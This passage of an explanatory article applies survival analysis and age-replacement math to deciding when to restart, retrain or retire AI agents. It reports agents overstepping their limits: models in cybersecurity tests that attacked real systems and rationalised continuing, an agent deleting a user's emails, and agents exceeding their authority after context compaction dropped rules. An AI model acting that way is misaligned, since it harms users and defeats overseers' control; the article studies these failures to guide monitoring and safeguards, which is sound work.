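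The runs in these four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, but the investigation did not identify length as the cause. A configuration error had connected the tests to the real internet, although, according to the prompts, there was no access. Anthropic also found that the models had acted recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. One model stopped its attack when it finally identified the systems as real. Stopping may have been luck, since the model usually continued when the researchers reran it from earlier points in the transcript.

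### The missing denominator

One well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happened, which is often enough to design a test. OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures of its long-running model and found that improving on those evaluations made the model safer in actual use.

Case reports can't provide a rate, because they leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose the press reports 20 incidents from the first hour of agents' runs and 5 from the tenth. If a million runs started and only 10,000 reached the tenth hour, the hazard was one in 50,000 in the first hour and one in 2,000 in the tenth, which is 25 times as high despite the smaller number of incidents. If 250,000 runs had reached the tenth hour, the two hazards would have been equal.

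The reported incidents are also unrepresentative. Most people who lose 200 emails to an agent won't make the news. Yue's case was discussed on the main stage of Mobile World Congress, a large technology conference (Fortune, 2026), probably because her job is to keep AI under control. Details also change in the retelling. A speaker at the conference said that the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails.

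Unusually, Anthropic reported how many transcripts it searched when investigating the cybersecurity incidents, but the incident rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. The first search found three incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. After finding a fourth, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work and found no others as severe, so the four incidents amount to one per 120 million. The larger collection includes many runs that could not have caused such an incident because they had no internet access. The smaller one consists of cybersecurity tests, in which the models had instructions to attack a target and ran without the usual cyber safeguards.

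Even the number of failures depends on how they are counted. The four incidents involved seven runs, four of which attacked the same company in the same test. Those four runs shared a configuration error and a misleading prompt, so counting them as independent failures would overstate the evidence about the hazard.

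## Using a hazard estimate to decide when to restart, retrain or retire

Unlike public incident reports, an operator's logs include the runs in which nothing went wrong. An operator can use these logs to estimate a hazard and calculate whether restarting an agent on a schedule would cost less than waiting for it to fail. The calculation is simple, but collecting the right data and knowing what a restart resets are harder.

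### What to record

| Record for each run | Reason |
|---|---|
| Steps and tokens since the start, compactions so far, sessions since anyone cleared the memory, and the date | A hazard that rises on one clock can look flat on another |
| The first task failure, confirmed by something other than the agent's own report | This is the performance event |
| The first attempt to break a standing rule, including attempts that the software blocked | This is the safety event, and tight permissions could otherwise hide it |
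| How the run ended: failed, finished, stopped by a user, out of budget or cut off by an update | Runs that end without a failure count as censored |
| Every change to the model, harness, prompts, tools or permissions | Each version needs its own record |
| The result of a check at fixed steps, such as 50 and 100 | Checks date the failures and show how the hazard changes within a run |
| The job, and any memory, server or configuration shared with other runs | Repeated jobs reveal frailty, and shared parts reveal failures that are not independent |

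In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) kept records of this kind for 194 runs of a coding agent. They ran hidden tests after every action, so the recorded time of success did not depend on the agent's own claim. They also separated runs that ended in a formatting failure from runs that were still going at the limit.

An operator can use the fixed checks to test directly whether the hazard rises. Suppose the operator runs one job ten times, and eight runs are still sound at step 50 but only four at step 100. By Zhao's formula, the estimated chance that two runs of this job both last 50 steps is (8 × 7)/(10 × 9), or 62%. If the second 50 steps were no riskier than the first, at least 62% of runs should last 100 steps, but only 40% did. One job is weak evidence, so the operator would average both figures over many jobs.

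### The age-replacement rule

Under an age-replacement policy, an engineer replaces a part when it fails or when it reaches age T, whichever comes first. Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan set out the mathematics in a 1965 textbook. *Software rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995) applied the idea to programs that run continuously, which can wear out as small errors build up. It proposed stopping a program gracefully and restarting it from a clean internal state, preferably while it was idle, and described doing this in an AT&T system that collected billing data. *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, by Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, cites the Patriot missile-defence system, where accumulated errors led to a failure that killed people.

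If c_p is the cost of a planned restart and c_f the cost of a failure, the average cost per step is

C(T) = [c_p S(T) + c_f (1 − S(T))] / ∫₀ᵀ S(t) dt

The numerator is the expected cost of one run, which either reaches step T and gets a planned restart or fails first. The denominator is the average number of steps the run lasts. An operator can use a Kaplan–Meier estimate of S without fitting a curve. The integral then becomes the sum S(0) + S(1) + … + S(T − 1), and a spreadsheet can calculate C(T) for every T in the data.

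In this example with invented numbers, times to failure follow a Weibull distribution with shape k = 2 and a scale of 100 steps, and a failure costs 20 times as much as a restart.

| Restart at step | Runs that fail first | Cost per step, in restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.12 |
| 23 | 5% | 0.088 |
| 50 | 22% | 0.11 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.17 |
| Never | 100% | 0.23 |

The best time to restart is about step 23, which cuts the cost by about 60%. At that point the hazard is 0.46% per step, and the expected extra cost of failing at the next step, (c_f − c_p) × h(T), has risen to the policy's average cost per step. After that, each step costs more than the average. Restarting anywhere between steps 15 and 35 costs at most 10% more than the minimum.

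The formula assumes a very long series of identical runs. Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen instead minimise the expected cost per unit of time in a single run, in *Nonparametric adaptive age replacement with a one-cycle criterion*. This suits an operator who revises the estimate after each run. They prove that it leads to earlier replacement if the hazard rises steadily. In the example, the restart would move to about step 16.

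### Why the shape decides the policy

The next table keeps the average time to failure at 89 steps and changes only the shape of the hazard:

| Shape k | Hazard | Cost per step, never restarting | Cost per step, restarting at step 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Falls | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| 1 | Constant | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 2 | Rises | 0.23 | 0.09 |

With a constant hazard, a fresh run is as risky as an old one, so a scheduled restart adds overhead without reducing the risk of failure. With a falling hazard, a restart raises the risk, because it replaces a run that has survived its riskiest steps with one that still has to go through them. Denardo and Fox (1966), in *Nonoptimality of Planned Replacement in Intervals of Decreasing Failure Rate*, proved that the best replacement age never lies where the failure rate is falling. Even a rising hazard doesn't guarantee that scheduled restarts are worthwhile,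 because it may level off before a failure becomes likely enough to justify them.

The dispute over METR's data therefore affects whether to restart agents on a schedule. For Claude Opus 4.6, the curve fitted across tasks, taken at face value, implies never doing so, while the estimate from repeated runs would favour restarts. In the table, the wrong policy multiplies the cost by about 2.5 in either direction, so neither is a safe default. Because of frailty, an operator who pools easy and hard jobs could choose the wrong policy even with good logs.

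The advice reverses when a restart is meant to rescue an agent that seems stuck. The relevant quantity is then the completion hazard, the chance that an agent that hasn't finished will finish at the next step. Jain and Vedam show that a falling completion hazard favours restarts, since a new attempt is more likely to finish soon than the old one.

They also found that restart times transfer poorly between models. On seven programming tasks, restarting GPT-5.6 Luna after 16 model calls instead of letting it use all 30 raised its estimated success rate by 2.3 percentage points, a gain they later traced to a single failed run. The same cutoff lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate by 42 points, because that model often finished after call 16.

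### What a restart loses and what it keeps

Under the simple rule, a restarted agent counts as new and each restart has a fixed cost. In practice, the new agent has to reread files and work out again what the old one knew. If this doubled the restart cost in the first example, the best time to restart would move from step 23 to about step 34.

What a new agent receives from the stopped run can matter more than when the restart happens. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a small model to predict when a coding agent would fail. When it predicted failure, they stopped the run and started a new one. Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of its test problems without interruption and 66.8% with restarts from scratch. When the new agent could inspect the old agent's code edits and choose whether to use them, it solved 71.8%. They didn't pass on a written summary because they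 had noticed that long summaries led the new agent back into the old one's faulty reasoning.

Stored notes can have the same effect. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left agents on a simulated island for 30 hours, clearing their context every hour but keeping their files. Most of the agents' notes helped them in later tests, but deleting one false belief from the notes improved performance. A restart that keeps the notes resets the age of an agent's context but not the age of its memory.

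*Optimizing System Quality of Service through Rejuvenation for Long-Running Applications* (2018) describes a similar distinction in ordinary software. A "cold" rejuvenation returns the system to its initial state, while a "warm" one takes less effort but leaves the system in the failure-prone state it was already in. Compaction resembles the warm kind, because it frees space while the agent continues from a summary of its own history. It can leave the agent worse off if the summary omits a rule, as many did in the runs that Salle and colleagues studied.

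Restarting on an alarm avoids interrupting healthy runs, but only if the alarm is right and the new attempt can succeed. Jain and Vedam express the change in the success rate as

gain = (1 − q) × τ × p − q × φ × (1 − p)

Here q is the chance that the current run would succeed if left alone, p is the chance that a restarted run would succeed, τ is the share of failing runs that trigger the alarm, and φ is the share of successful runs that trigger it. Suppose half of runs would succeed, and the alarm stops 90% of failing runs and 10% of successful ones. If restarted runs succeed 80% of the time, the overall success rate rises from 50% to 85%, but with the same alarm it falls to 45% if they never succeed. An operator therefore needs to record what happens after restarts as well as before them.

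*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) found that even a milder intervention, refreshing an agent's outdated view of its environment, rescued some tasks but caused others to fail. Choosing when to refresh raised the success rate by three points over 300 test runs.

### When performance and safety call for different times

The best restart time for an agent can differ between its two hazards, failing at the task and breaking a rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent fails at its task at a constant 1% per step. It breaks a rule at 0.01% per step until the harness compacts the context at step 60, and at 0.5% per step afterwards. Either kind of failure ends the run, but a task failure is as bad as 20 restarts and a broken rule is as bad as 1,000.

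Because the task-failure hazard is constant, the agent should never restart on a schedule if only performance matters. When both criteria count, it should restart just before step 60, which lowers the total cost from about 2.5 to 0.31 per step. An operator who logged only task failures would have no reason to suspect that scheduled restarts help.

Instead of restarting the agent, an operator could have the harness keep the rules through the compaction. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents overstepped their authority in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the limits on what they could do, and in none when it kept them. If the rule-breaking hazard then stayed at 0.01%, restarting at step 60 would no longer be justified. However, agents in the inbox experiment sometimes deleted emails even after the harness had repeated the rule, so an operator should measure the hazard with this fix in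 place before relying on the fix.

Some operators may not want to put a number on the harm from a broken rule, and may prefer to limit the chance of a breach in each run. Such a limit can mislead. With a constant hazard of 0.01% per step, cutting runs from 100 steps to 50 about halves the chance of a breach in each run. But the same work then takes twice as many runs, so the expected number of breaches doesn't change.

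### What operators do now

No published deployment of AI agents appears to use a fitted hazard to set restart times. Cloos and colleagues reset their agents every hour, but they chose this interval from experience, after agents that relied on compaction alone became idle within a few hours. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes Wink, which adds corrective guidance when it detects misbehaviour. Wink was tested in production for 15 days, but it responds to an agent's behaviour regardless of the agent's age. Dexing Liu's trial of a health score had too few severe drops to estimate a hazard.

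*Many Steps into One* (2026) uses survival analysis for a related decision, when to retire an outdated procedure from an agent's memory. It treats retirement as the event and the end of the data as censoring. In replays of recorded results, two rules modelled on earlier systems took a median of 37 and 21 checked uses to retire such a procedure. Their average delays, with each delay capped at 1,000 uses, were much longer, at about 300 and 258, because a few outdated procedures survived for a very long time. An operator who looked only at the medians would have missed these.

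### Retraining and retiring on the calendar clock

For knowledge and data drift, the decision is when to retrain or replace a model. According to *When to Retrain* (2026), most teams retrain either every night, after a dashboard alarm, or after somebody notices a problem. It also notes that the old model keeps making predictions while the new one trains.

A hazard is the wrong tool if accuracy declines gradually, because there may be no single moment of failure. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) instead weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of mistakes, using forecasts of future performance. In the simplest case, retraining costs C and every month of age adds g to the monthly cost of errors. The average monthly cost of retraining every T months is then

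C/T + gT/2

Suppose retraining a model costs C, and each month of age adds g to the monthly cost of its errors. If the team retrains every T months, retraining and the added errors together cost an average of C/T + gT/2 per month, which is lowest at T = √(2C/g). With C = $10,000 and g = $200, the best interval is ten months. If retraining takes a month, the team should start it nine months after the last update.

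Retraining won't fix every decline. If performance fell on the day of an update, going back to the previous version may be cheaper and quicker. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) assigns separate costs to retraining, alerting a person and rolling back. To choose sensibly between them, an operator needs a log that dates every change.

Most operators of language models can't retrain them, only switch to a newer one. The switch can damage stored memory. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the model partway through a run, memory systems that retrieve old text lost almost nothing, but one that rewrites itself lost up to 64 percentage points more of its stored facts than it did in a matching run without the switch. The old hazard estimate also stops applying, as DeepSeek's result with Luna's cutoff shows, so the operator has to collect new data before setting a new schedule.

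### Rare catastrophes and unobserved run lengths

An operator may never have seen the failure that matters most. If n independent runs contain no breach, the highest breach rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the p that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is roughly 3/n. After 3,000 clean runs, the rate could still be 0.1%, or about 1,000 breaches in a million runs. The clean result in *The Missing Boundary* is weaker still, because 100 runs without a breach would allow a rate of 3% even if they were all independent.

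Runs that share a model, a configuration or a faulty tool are not independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs came from 30 configurations, and a faulty configuration would fail in every run. The operator has then seen only 30 independent cases, so up to 9.5% of configurations could be faulty. More runs of the same 30 configurations would not lower that figure.

The bound also applies only to runs as long as those in the test. If each of the 3,000 runs lasted 50 steps, they cover 150,000 steps, which limits a constant hazard to 0.002% per step and the risk over a 1,000-step run to about 2%. But if the harness first compacts the context at step 200, the test doesn't measure the risk after that point. Compaction may also depend on tokens rather than steps, in which case a job with large files could trigger it well before step 50. Summer Yue's agent behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, probably because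 the inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

We can't use a fitted curve to find a threshold that no run has reached. Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen note that if the calculated replacement age exceeds the longest observed time to failure, the data do not support planned replacement. Jain and Vedam likewise never evaluate a restart time beyond the length they observed. When they extended 20 runs from 30 calls to 60, none succeeded in the extra calls, but with so few runs this result is still consistent with a late success rate of up to 13.9%.

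Measuring wear directly doesn't remove the problem. Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, ran six installations of language-model serving software for 36 hours each. All six slowly leaked memory, but none crashed and users would hardly have noticed a difference. Among the three main installations, the worst leak would reach only about 110 MB after 30 days if it continued at the same rate. But memory use in that installation grew in jumps, so a straight line fitted to 36 hours of data may not accurately predict growth over a month.

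Once a restart schedule ends every run at step 23, the operator collects no more data about later steps and can't tell whether an update has made longer runs safer or more dangerous. The operator could keep collecting that data by letting a random sample of runs continue in a sandbox, where they can't do any harm.

The cost formula may not be useful for the worst outcomes. If a breach would cost as much as a million restarts, and its rate is somewhere between zero and 0.1% per run, the expected cost per run is somewhere between zero and 1,000 restarts. No plausible amount of testing will narrow that range enough to choose a restart time. Removing the agent's permission to perform the dangerous action, or requiring a person to approve it, limits the damage without a hazard estimate.
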